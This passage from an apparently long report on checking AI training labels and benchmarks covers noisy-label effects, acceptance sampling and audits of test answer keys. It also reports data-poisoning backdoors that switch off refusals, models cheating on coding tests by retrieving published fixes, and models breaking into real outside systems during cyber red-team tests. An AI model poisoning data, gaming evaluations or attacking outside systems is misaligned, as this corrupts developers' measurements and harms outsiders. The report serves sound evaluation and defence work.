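That is a probability of 64%. The program then marks the workers again, using these probabilities as part marks. X now earns 0.36 of a mark for each of her 11 lone answers, instead of nothing. The program uses the new accuracy figures to recalculate the probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the numbers barely change.

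The accuracy estimates settle at 95% for X and 70% for Y and Z. At those values, X has a 78% chance of being right when she disagrees with both Y and Z, so the program overrules the majority on the 11 pairs where that happens. If the estimates are correct, this raises the accuracy of the final labels from 89% to 95%. The program rates X higher because she agreed with each of the others on 68 pairs, while Y and Z agreed with each other on only 58.

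This example is simplified to use a single accuracy figure for each worker. The full method estimates a confusion matrix for each worker, a small table of how often they give each answer when A is right and when B is right. This can identify someone who is reliable on safe replies but misses most of the dangerous ones. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a related method, GLAD, that also estimates how hard each item is, so a worker with a run of difficult tasks doesn't look careless.

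In the study by He and colleagues, 20 people labelled each passage using a simple task page and another 20 using a more elaborate one. With five categories, a majority vote was right on only 44% to 48% of passages. On the elaborate page, the simplified Dawid–Skene method reached 51.7%, and 81.5% after the team deleted all submissions from workers it had barred. On the simple page, the method reached only 67.1% after the same step. Its accuracy evidently depends a great deal on which workers remain in the data.

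Researchers now also use the method to combine the answers of AI models. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two models and used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates. Starting from human labels is particularly useful with only two labellers, because a disagreement between them doesn't show which one is right.

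*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the method assumes workers' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Copying from a chatbot breaks this assumption and can make the ratings unfair as well as inaccurate. Suppose Y and Z paste from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, while X works alone and is right 90% of the time. Y and Z always agree, so the method rates them 100% accurate. X agrees with them on 74% of pairs, so the method rates her 74% accurate, the lowest of the three, although she is the best worker. A few gold items would expose the mistake, and so might the scoring method that checks for agreement a chatbot can't explain.

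### Disagreement that isn't an error

Kappa and Dawid–Skene are most useful when each item has a right answer. A worker who prefers a reply to a parent that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine has made a mistake, but careful workers may disagree about whether a blunt reply is better than a gentle one because they want different things. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) argue in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that agreement measures are neither necessary nor sufficient for good data.

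A developer can separate many of these cases by asking workers whether each reply is correct and, as a separate question, which one they prefer. It can also show a worker the same pair again some weeks later. If she contradicts herself, her label was partly chance. If she and her colleagues each repeat their earlier answers, their disagreement is probably real.

A worker's fluent explanation of a choice is weak evidence that the worker had a firm preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between chatbot replies and then justify each choice on a new page. Four times per person, the new page showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many defended the wrong reply. However, they may have been less attentive than paid specialists, and the new page did not show the two replies side by side.

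Where the disagreement is real, the developer should record how the labels split, not only the majority's answer. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the reward model should score A about 0.41 higher than B. If the developer keeps only the majority's answer, every label for that pair is A, and training pushes the scores apart as though nobody had preferred B.

### What random errors do to a model

If 20% of labels are random clicks between two choices, about 10% of all labels are wrong, because half of the random clicks are right by luck. Random errors like these narrow the gap between the reward model's scores for the better and worse replies, but the better reply still scores higher, so a large set of labels with these errors will usually produce the right ranking.

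Experiments consistently show that models tolerate a fair amount of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model on ratings after replacing some of them with random ones. The model picked the better answer on 80.4% of RewardBench, a standard test, when a quarter of the ratings were random. That fell to 75.7% when half were random and 53.2%, close to guessing, when all were.

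In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how wrong labels affect the finished language model. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, flipped between 5% and 50% of the labels, and trained a smaller model on the result. They then measured the trained model's win rate, the share of prompts on which it beat the model they had started with. While the share of flipped labels was below 30%, flipping another ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model slightly when 45% of the labels were flipped, but made it worse at 50%.

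Those models were small and are now old, but newer ones follow a similar pattern. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) flipped labels in two public datasets, trained reward models on them, and used the reward models to pick replies. The table gives the win rate of the picked replies against the original model's:

| Model and task | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
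|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, conversation | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, conversation | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

The "no added flips" column still includes some label errors, since the public datasets already contained them. The results still differ a lot by model. Llama lost less than two points in conversation when a fifth of the labels were wrong, while Qwen lost about eight.

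The same work tested a training method that makes allowance for bad labels. Let d be the lead that the reward model gives to the reply labelled better. Ordinary training applies the penalty −log[e^d / (e^d + 1)], which grows without limit as d becomes more negative, so the labels that the model finds most implausible have the strongest pull. The corrected penalty is:

−log[(e^d + a) / (e^d + 1)], where a = η / (1 − η)

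Here η is the developer's estimate of the share of flipped labels. If η is 20%, a is 0.25, and a label that contradicts the model by five points carries a penalty of about 1.4 instead of 5. With 40% of labels flipped, the correction raised Qwen's win rate in conversation from 43.9% to 58.2%. But it also weakens correct labels that contradict the model's confident mistakes, so it isn't a reason to accept a bad batch.

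A developer may not notice the damage from wrong labels. Wu swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels for two reward models. With 10% swapped, accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 points. The average score gap between better and worse replies had halved by the time 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. A smaller gap does no harm if the replies are still ranked correctly, but with half the labels swapped, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 replies was no better than choosing at random. The scores of the chosen replies still kept rising, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought training was going well.

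The harm from wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, the reward model nearly lost its ability to tell good replies from bad. Swapping the 30% with the widest gaps did much less harm. People are most likely to mislabel close pairs, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a wrong label separately for each item. An experiment that flips labels evenly across all pairs may make real mistakes look less harmful than they are.

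### Labels that someone has chosen to do harm

Coordinated wrong labels can do more harm than the same number of random ones, which mostly cancel out. Suppose a batch of 10,000 labels contains 1,500 about medicines. If 20% of the answers are random clicks, about half of those clicks are wrong, giving about 1,000 wrong labels in the batch and 150 among those on medicines. If a group of workers instead places all 1,000 wrong labels among those on medicines, two thirds of the labels on that subject favour the worse reply. The reward model then learns to prefer the worse reply on that subject, even though 90% of the labels in the batch are still right.

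*RLHFPoison* (2023) compared carefully chosen flips of preference labels with random ones as ways to make a model write longer answers. The carefully chosen flips worked much better.

A very small number of bad items can sometimes be enough to corrupt a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They added harmful documents to the training text so that a particular phrase would make a model produce gibberish. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

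Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a fairly harmless outcome, because it is easy to measure. They also ran a smaller set of fine-tuning experiments in which a hidden phrase switched off a model's refusals, and there too the number of bad examples mattered more than their share. They mention outside contractors as a possible route for inserting bad examples, but note that few people have studied how practical this would be. In one of their tests, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

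Preference labels may behave similarly. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), about 100 coordinated votes made a small model measurably more likely to repeat a false claim about the stock market, and adding ordinary feedback did not cancel the effect. *SAFER* (2025) describes earlier research that planted hidden behaviour by corrupting 0.5% of preference data.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), however, found that training through a reward model was surprisingly robust to deliberate mislabelling, even though nobody in the experiment checked the labels. It suggests that the method tolerates sabotage because it already has to tolerate disagreement among ordinary workers. The paper tested only a few sabotage strategies, and a determined group might find a more effective one.

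A random sample offers little protection against a small attack. If 250 of 50,000 items are bad, an expert who reads 300 has a 22% chance of seeing none of them, and one who finds one or two would probably take them for honest mistakes. The developer is more likely to detect an attack if it sorts the errors it finds by worker and subject. Thirty mistakes by one worker may be normal in a large project, but they are suspicious if they all favour the same company's product. The developer can also make an attack harder by limiting the share of labels one worker can supply on any subject, though a group with several accounts could get round the limit.

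### Expert review and the decision

Gold items and agreement statistics help find weak workers, but the decision to accept a batch should rest on a random sample that experts relabel. The experts should answer before they see the worker's label, or they may be swayed by it. Reading real examples also catches faults that workers didn't cause. According to Wu, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, picked the wrong preferred reply in nearly half of the examples, and people found it by reading the data months after the dataset's release.

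The developer has to decide in advance what counts as an error. Gao and colleagues cite a study in which 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences differed from the reference answers. If every such difference counted as an error, hardly any batch would pass a 10% limit. It is better to let the expert mark each label as right, wrong or arguable, and count only the wrong ones.

Small samples give imprecise estimates of error rates. Klie and colleagues calculate that if 5% of the labels in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, a sample of 100 gives an estimate of 5% plus or minus about 4 percentage points. They recommend acceptance sampling, a method the US military first used to check equipment on delivery. To decide whether to accept a batch without measuring its error rate exactly, the buyer and seller agree on one error rate that is clearly acceptable and one that clearly isn't, then choose a sample size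 and a maximum number of errors that will usually distinguish batches at the two rates.

Suppose the developer is happy with 5% wrong labels and unwilling to accept 10%. A suitable rule for a batch of 10,000 is to check 300 labels at random and accept the batch if no more than 21 are wrong. If e is the true error rate, the chance of accepting the batch is the sum, for every k from 0 to 21, of:

C(300, k) × e^k × (1 − e)^(300 − k)

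C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels from 300. The formula assumes the batch is much larger than the sample, which is close enough to true here.

| True share of wrong labels | Chance the developer accepts the batch |
|---|---|
| 3% | more than 99.9% |
| 5% | 95.1% |
| 7% | about 56% |
| 10% | 4.6% |
| 12% | less than 1% |

The vendor therefore has a 4.9% risk of having a batch rejected when 5% of its labels are wrong, and the developer has a 4.6% risk of accepting a batch when 10% are wrong. For error rates between 5% and 10%, the result depends partly on luck, so both sides should be willing to accept either decision.

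Checking fewer labels raises the risk of both rejecting good batches and accepting bad ones. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency, gives the example of checking 52 items and allowing up to three errors. With the same two error rates, that rule would reject 26% of good batches and accept 22% of bad ones.

The expert's own mistakes can make the rule give the wrong result. If she misjudges 3% of labels, a batch with 5% wrong labels will appear to have 7.7%, and the developer will reject it more than 60% of the time. A second expert should recheck every label the first one calls wrong. This adds about 23 checks and removes most of the false alarms.

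The developer can save work by stopping early. The batch fails once the expert has confirmed 22 errors, which takes about 110 checks if 20% of the labels are wrong. Under more elaborate plans, the developer decides after each check whether to accept the batch, reject it or continue. Klie and colleagues tested one such plan on a well-known dataset with errors in 6.4% of its sentences. Under their strict limits, it needed 92 checks on average, compared with 585 for a single fixed sample.

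A failed batch may be worth repairing if the errors have a clear source. If most of them come from five workers, the vendor can replace everything those five submitted. If they come from one confusing instruction, the vendor can rewrite it and redo the affected items. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) found that two models trained on a cleaned version of a public preference dataset scored higher than models trained on the original, but a reward model gave the scores, so it is hard to say how much better a reader would have found the answers. If the errors are spread evenly across workers and subjects, the vendor would have to redo nearly everything, and the developer should reject the batch.

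After the vendor repairs a batch, the developer needs to check a new random sample, because the vendor may have corrected only the labels the expert marked wrong. The developer should also limit how many times a vendor can resubmit a batch. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the vendor submits the same batch three times, with a new sample checked each time, the batch has about a 13% chance of being accepted.

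Labels on subjects where a mistake could hurt someone need a separate check. If 200 of the 10,000 labels concern drug doses, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them. If the rest of the batch is good, it would almost certainly pass even with all 200 wrong, so the expert should read all 200.

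## Checking test questions, answer keys and human comparison scores

A model can learn from labels even if 5% of them are wrong, but the same error rate matters more in a test. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a one-point gap between two strong models may come entirely from errors in the key.

### How a vendor makes a test

Suppose a developer orders a chemistry test of 500 questions. The vendor pays chemists to write questions with answers, and other chemists to review them. It turns the answers into a key, or writes grading code for tasks like repairing a program. It keeps some questions secret so that models can't train on them. Finally, it gives the test to a group of people, whose scores the developer uses to compare a model with a chemist.

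Each step may have been done differently from how it was described. A question writer may have taken her question from a website that models have already trained on, asked a chatbot for it, or built it from a former employer's file that she had no right to use. A reviewer who reads the answer before trying the question may find it convincing and approve it without working it out. Grading code may accept only one solution and reject other good ones. The developer of the model being tested may have seen questions that were supposed to be secret, and the comparison group described as experts may have been students who rushed.

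### Wrong answers in tests written by experts

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished maths problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it would release new scores after people had checked the flags.

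The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. The old version therefore had 350 problems, and the share with errors was:

(135 + 12) / 350 = 42%

In the hardest tier the figure was 19 out of 50, or 38%, so the errors were not concentrated in the problems that are hardest to check. A correction can change a problem's wording as well as its answer, so the old key wasn't necessarily wrong in all 147 cases. Epoch AI was auditing its own test, and outsiders can't repeat most of the work because it has published only 12 of the problems.

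Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose after the correction but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. If so, the old scores were a fair guide to which models were better at maths, but they understated how good the models were.

FutureHouse, an outside group that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, carried out the best-known audit of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions written by specialists in dozens of subjects. It examined the 321 chemistry and biology questions that contained only text. Its AI agent compared the official answers with published research, and independent experts took part in the review. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that about 30% of the answers directly contradicted the literature.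 Around half were supported, and the verdict on the remaining fifth depended on how one read the question.

That is roughly 96 faulty answers in an eighth of the test. The figure doesn't cover the maths or history questions, and some of the answers counted as faulty may be correct, because published papers can be wrong. Scale AI, one of the test's makers, later checked the test itself and put the error rate at 18%, which is still high for a test written by specialists.

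The original reviewers had little chance of catching these mistakes. They spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The makers probably made things worse by selecting questions that the best models of the time got wrong.

Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. Models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, and these are discarded, leaving 190. Nearly all the faulty questions remain, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The final test has about 240 questions, of which about 50, or 21%, are faulty. If the models had answered 90% of the sound questions correctly, the faulty share would be about 34%. A vendor that pays only for questions that the latest model is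 marked wrong on will therefore receive a growing proportion of faulty ones as models improve, even if its writers are as careful as before.

### Grading code that fails correct programs

Coding benchmarks grade a model's code by running tests on it instead of comparing it with an answer key. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and has to change the code to solve the problem. Hidden tests then run on the result. The programmers who originally solved the problems wrote most of these tests to check their own solutions.

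OpenAI put the set together in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates and keeping 500. In February 2026 it went back to 138 of these, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the result as 59.4% with serious faults, which works out as follows:

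| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one of the 49, the tests load a function called get_annotation. The description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In one of the 26, the tests check three bugs that the original programmer fixed at once, but the description covers only one of them.

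The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not examine the other 362. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole set, since OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a good model kept failing. For the same reason, the audit was unlikely to catch tests so lenient that wrong solutions pass, because a model rarely fails those.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had made from longer tasks in several programming languages.

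### How models scored 80% on a test with 30% broken tasks

Five months later, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder reported that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its coding index in mid-June.

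An automated filter examined the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the true number may be higher.

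If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so some broken tasks must have been passable. Part of the explanation is that "broken" includes tests that are too lenient, which can raise a score. Even so, this doesn't account for all the passes:

| | AI agents and researcher | Five engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
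| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken mainly because tests are too lenient | 30 | 69 |
| Sound or too lenient | 561 (76.7%) | 551 (75.4%) |
| Passes at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Passes still to explain | 26 | 36 |

The last row is a minimum because it assumes the model solved every sound task. So models must have passed at least a few dozen tasks whose tests probably reject many correct solutions. A model can pass such a task by guessing the function name the tests expect or inferring it from the surrounding code. It can also pass if it learned the original solution in training or found it during the test.

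Looking up the known fix during the test turned out to be common. Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* how the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix. When Cursor removed the project's history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It fell by much less than 63%, evidently because the model could solve most of those tasks without help.

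Cursor sells a coding model, so it had something to gain from showing that a rival's score was inflated. But its own model lost even more, 20.7 points, and Scale AI found a drop of similar size. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model passed 351 tasks after copying the published solution, and still passed only 237 of them once Scale AI blocked the site. The 114 lost passes are 15.6% of the test.

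Dan and colleagues then repaired it. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the work, and the team changed 391 tasks and discarded 89. Those 480 tasks are 66% of the original set, but the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because about half of the 480 needed changes only to the grading set-up or a note about the computing environment.

Whenever an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original version nor the solution had to solve the task from the new text. If the second engineer's solution failed the hidden tests, the rewrite didn't go into the new version. In one task, the hidden tests required a program to drop ".app" from the end of an application's name, but this requirement was missing from the instructions. No system had passed that task before the engineers added it, and all five systems they tried afterward passed.

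The best system scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, so tests that reject correct answers are no longer much of a problem, but tests that accept wrong answers still are. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model write deliberately wrong solutions, and at least one passed the tests in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. This doesn't mean that 23% of ordinary passes are wrong, because a model trying to solve a task seldom writes the kind of answer that Rajan's model was set up to produce.

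### Who paid for FrontierMath, and who could see it

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the test. According to Fortune (2025), a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the web forum LessWrong that mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented the organisation from disclosing it earlier. He also acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions.

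Epoch AI gave a fuller reply in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's model on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the funder. It requested this before announcing the test in November 2024 and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. However, the agreement had not stopped Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it conceded that it should have communicated with them more systematically.

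Epoch AI also promised a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not get. Besiroglu had described this set in Fortune as unseen by OpenAI. But according to the fuller reply, OpenAI would receive the problems, and Epoch AI was still finalising the set, so nobody could have used it to check the December score.

None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Commenters on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion, pointed out that the promise not to train on them was only verbal, and that breaking a written one would carry more legal risk. But a developer can benefit from access to the problems without training on them. Suppose it has ten equally good versions of a model, each with a true score of 25%, and tests them all on 250 problems. By luck alone, the best of the ten could score about four points too high, and the developer would be tempted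 to announce that version.

### Who should hold the secret questions

A developer that uses a test only for its own decisions can hold the questions itself, provided the staff who train the model can't open them. For a public comparison between companies, the holder should be an organisation that neither trains models nor sells training data. A labelling vendor that also sells training data to those companies, as Mercor does, is a poor choice. If such a vendor holds the questions anyway, its contract should at least forbid it from reselling them or asking the same writers for near copies.

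The holder should keep the questions secret as well as the answers, because a developer that has only the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them. This gets difficult once testing starts, because a commercial model usually runs on its developer's computers and the holder has to send the questions there. The developer can promise not to store them or train on them, but the holder has to rely on the developer's word. For an important decision, the holder can keep back a fresh set of questions, use it once, and assume afterwards that the developer has it.

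Comparing scores on known and secret questions can expose a leak if the holder picked the secret ones at random from the same pool. But with 250 known and 50 secret problems, the comparison is rather weak. The scores of a model whose true score is 70% on both sets could easily differ by up to 14 points by chance, so only a large gap would be good evidence of a leak.

In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommends that published tests be password-protected and that developers filter out of their training data any file containing a canary string, a unique code that test-makers add to identify test material. The filter works only if everyone who copies a question also copies the code.

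### The people in the comparison group

A claim that a model beats experts depends on the experts' performance as much as the model's, but some tests have no measured expert score. Epoch AI, for example, says a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. That is a useful guide to difficulty, but it isn't a score that specialists obtained under test conditions.

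When a vendor supplies human scores, the developer should ask who the people were, since "PhD-level" may mean a doctorate in another subject. It should also ask how many started and how many finished, because if the weaker half gave up, the average describes only those who stayed. Small groups give imprecise averages. If ten chemists' scores typically vary by 15 points around their average, the margin of error on that average is about 11 points either way.

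How hard the human test-takers try can determine whether a model appears to beat them. Suppose careful chemists would score 70%, but a quarter of the group rushes and scores 30%. The group's average falls to 60%, and a model that scores 65% appears to beat the experts. Paying a bonus for each correct answer encourages care, but it also encourages people to ask a chatbot.

AI use raises the human average instead. If unaided chemists score 60% and a fifth of the group pastes in answers from a chatbot that scores 85%, the average becomes 65%. The model being tested is then partly compared with another model, and may look less capable than it is. AI use varied so much between platforms in Xu and Malkin's survey that a vendor can't assume the problem is small. For high-stakes comparisons, the most reliable method is to pay people to take the test in a supervised room.

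People and models also need to be tested under comparable conditions. On FrontierMath, a model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Its score would not be comparable to that of a mathematician with one hour and a pencil. It is also unfair to compare a model's best result in ten attempts with a person's only attempt.

### Models that cheat

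Models sometimes pass a test in a way its makers didn't intend, such as by searching for a published fix. Evaluators call this cheating whether or not the rules forbade it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body within NIST, used AI tools to search its own test records for such cases.

The instructions were partly to blame. CAISI admits in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it had not told models they couldn't look up solutions to certain security exercises. One of its rules was also so strict that it ruled out research a human expert would normally do. CAISI has since rewritten its rules, and now runs coding tests offline and limits cyber tests to approved websites and software downloads.

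CAISI also found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this only by reading records others had published, because the test's documentation didn't specify a setting. Two honest organisations could therefore have published different scores for the same model. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, tries to avoid one source of such differences by running every model with the same software, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

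CAISI recommends looking for cheating by having several AI reviewers read the full record of each attempt, then having people check what the reviewers flag. The reviewers work better when given the intended solution. Starting with reviewers that flag too much is also better, since people can dismiss a false alarm but won't see a case that no reviewer flagged.

The findings of one review may not hold for later models. For Scale AI, Luo, Luu and colleagues examined 3,810 passes on five tests in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026). On the original version of SWE-bench Pro, they confirmed that Anthropic's Fable 5 cheated on 36 of the 49 tasks they compared, or 73%. The figure for its successor, Fable 5.1, was four of 36. For OpenAI's models, confirmed cheating fell from 71 of 104 to none of 96 in one generation.

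The conditions differed between models, so some of the fall may come from the set-up. AI models also judged the attempts, but two of the researchers labelled 39 by hand, and the AI judges matched them in all 31 cases where the two researchers agreed on the exact category. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5, so a developer comparing raw scores might have concluded that it was worse at programming. However, Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of the 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 no longer passed.

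### A checklist for accepting a test

A developer should be able to complete the following before it relies on a purchased test:

1. Get the names of everyone who paid for the test, everyone who has seen the secret questions or answers, and every company to which the vendor has sold similar material.
2. Trace a random sample of questions to their writers and sources, and search the web for their wording and solutions.
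3. Find out how the vendor selected questions. If it kept those that models failed, expect more errors than in the original submissions.
4. Run the grading code on the official solution, which should pass, and on an empty answer, which should fail. Then try correct solutions written in other ways and plausible wrong ones. The official solution alone is a weak check, because the tests were often written to fit it.
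5. Read the records of passes as well as failures, and repeat this for each new model.
6. Write down the tools, internet access, time limit and number of attempts, and use the same settings for every model.
7. For human scores, ask for each person's qualifications, pay, time spent and individual result, the number who dropped out, and what stopped them from using AI.
8. Have independent experts solve a random sample of questions without seeing the answers. When an expert disagrees with the key, a third person should decide who is right.

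The last check takes the most work per question, but a small sample can reveal fault rates as high as those found in these audits. If 30% of a test's questions are faulty and the experts recognise every fault, a sample of ten has only a 2.8% chance of missing them all. At 16.4%, the share established for SWE-bench Verified, a sample of 20 has the same chance. As in the provenance audit, a clean sample of 59 would show that fewer than 5% are faulty, and the developer can use acceptance sampling if it is willing to tolerate a few errors. Specialists may need a day for each of the hardest maths problems, so checking 59 would take one person about three months.

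## Running outside red-team tests within agreed limits

Unlike a wrong answer in a test key, which spoils a score, a mistake in a red-team test can harm outsiders, because the tester may give an AI model hacking tools and tell it to break into something. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into real organisations' systems during tests built by one vendor, Irregular. The tests were supposed to be offline, but the machines had a working internet connection.

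### Who does the testing

In an open contest, the organiser invites the public to get past a model's safeguards and usually pays for successful attacks. This suits a finished chatbot, because thousands of people will try ideas that a small team would miss. Testers need to make many attempts because most fail. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, the institute's tests of 22 models involved 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and turned up more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. But an organiser can't vet thousands of strangers, so a contest is a poor choice for an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

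Hired experts are better when judging a model's answers takes training. A chemist can tell that a convincing recipe wouldn't work, or that an innocent-looking question is one step in making something dangerous. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes how Scale AI used experts this way for DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale found that models usually answered even when they had recognised a possible harmful use. But experts are slow and expensive, and few chemists can also test whether a model could break into a laboratory's network.

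Specialist firms build whole environments for a model to attack. Irregular spent six months on FrontierCyber, a set of tests in which models try to break into real phones, databases and networks with their normal defences in place, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026). The firm hides markers inside these systems to show how far a model got, even if it never reached the goal. Few developers would build all this for one release. But several developers rely on the same firm, so one faulty environment can affect all of them.

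Government institutes can use knowledge that private testers lack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 100 staff, some from intelligence agencies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI reports such weaknesses to the developers so they can fix them. Governments may share less with everyone else. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the US government wants to test the most powerful models 30 days before release but doesn't plan to publish details of its method.

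### Agreeing on the set-up

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could steal a customer record from a medium-sized company, and hires a firm to build a simulated company network. Before anyone starts the model, the developer and the firm should agree in writing on eight points.

The purpose of the test comes first because the other settings depend on it. The firm should test the model with its safeguards off if the developer wants to know what the model can do, and with them on if the developer wants to know whether a member of the public could misuse the released product. Turning the safeguards off removes a layer of protection, so the network around the model has to be more secure.

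The *scope* should list the addresses the model may attack and rule out everything else, including any real company with a similar name. The firm should give the model the same list. For *internet access*, the two sides should write down an exact setting, such as "no machine in the test can connect to any outside address", because they could interpret a phrase like "simulated environment" differently.

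*Credentials*, such as passwords and access keys, should work only inside the test and expire when it ends. Each run should have its own credentials, so that a model can't use anything an earlier run left behind. For *live monitoring*, the agreement should name the person watching and the events that trigger an alarm.

*Stop conditions* might include any connection outside the permitted network, any sign of a real person's data, or a failure of the monitoring. Software should cut the connection immediately instead of waiting for someone to read an alert. The model also needs a way to give up. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

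Both sides need incident contacts who will answer at night, and they need to decide who will warn any outsider the test affects. A two-day contractual deadline for reporting problems is far too long if a model is attacking a stranger's server.

Most of these limits are standard when a company hires people to test its defences. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, points out that such agreements depend on the environment working the way both parties think it does. It recommends recording each run's actual configuration. If the vendor discovers a wrong network setting three months later, it can tell each developer which results came from the faulty set-up.

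### What went wrong in Irregular's tests

Irregular's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine on the network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told its Claude models that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls a "misunderstanding" between the company and Irregular. Neither company's account explains who misunderstood what.

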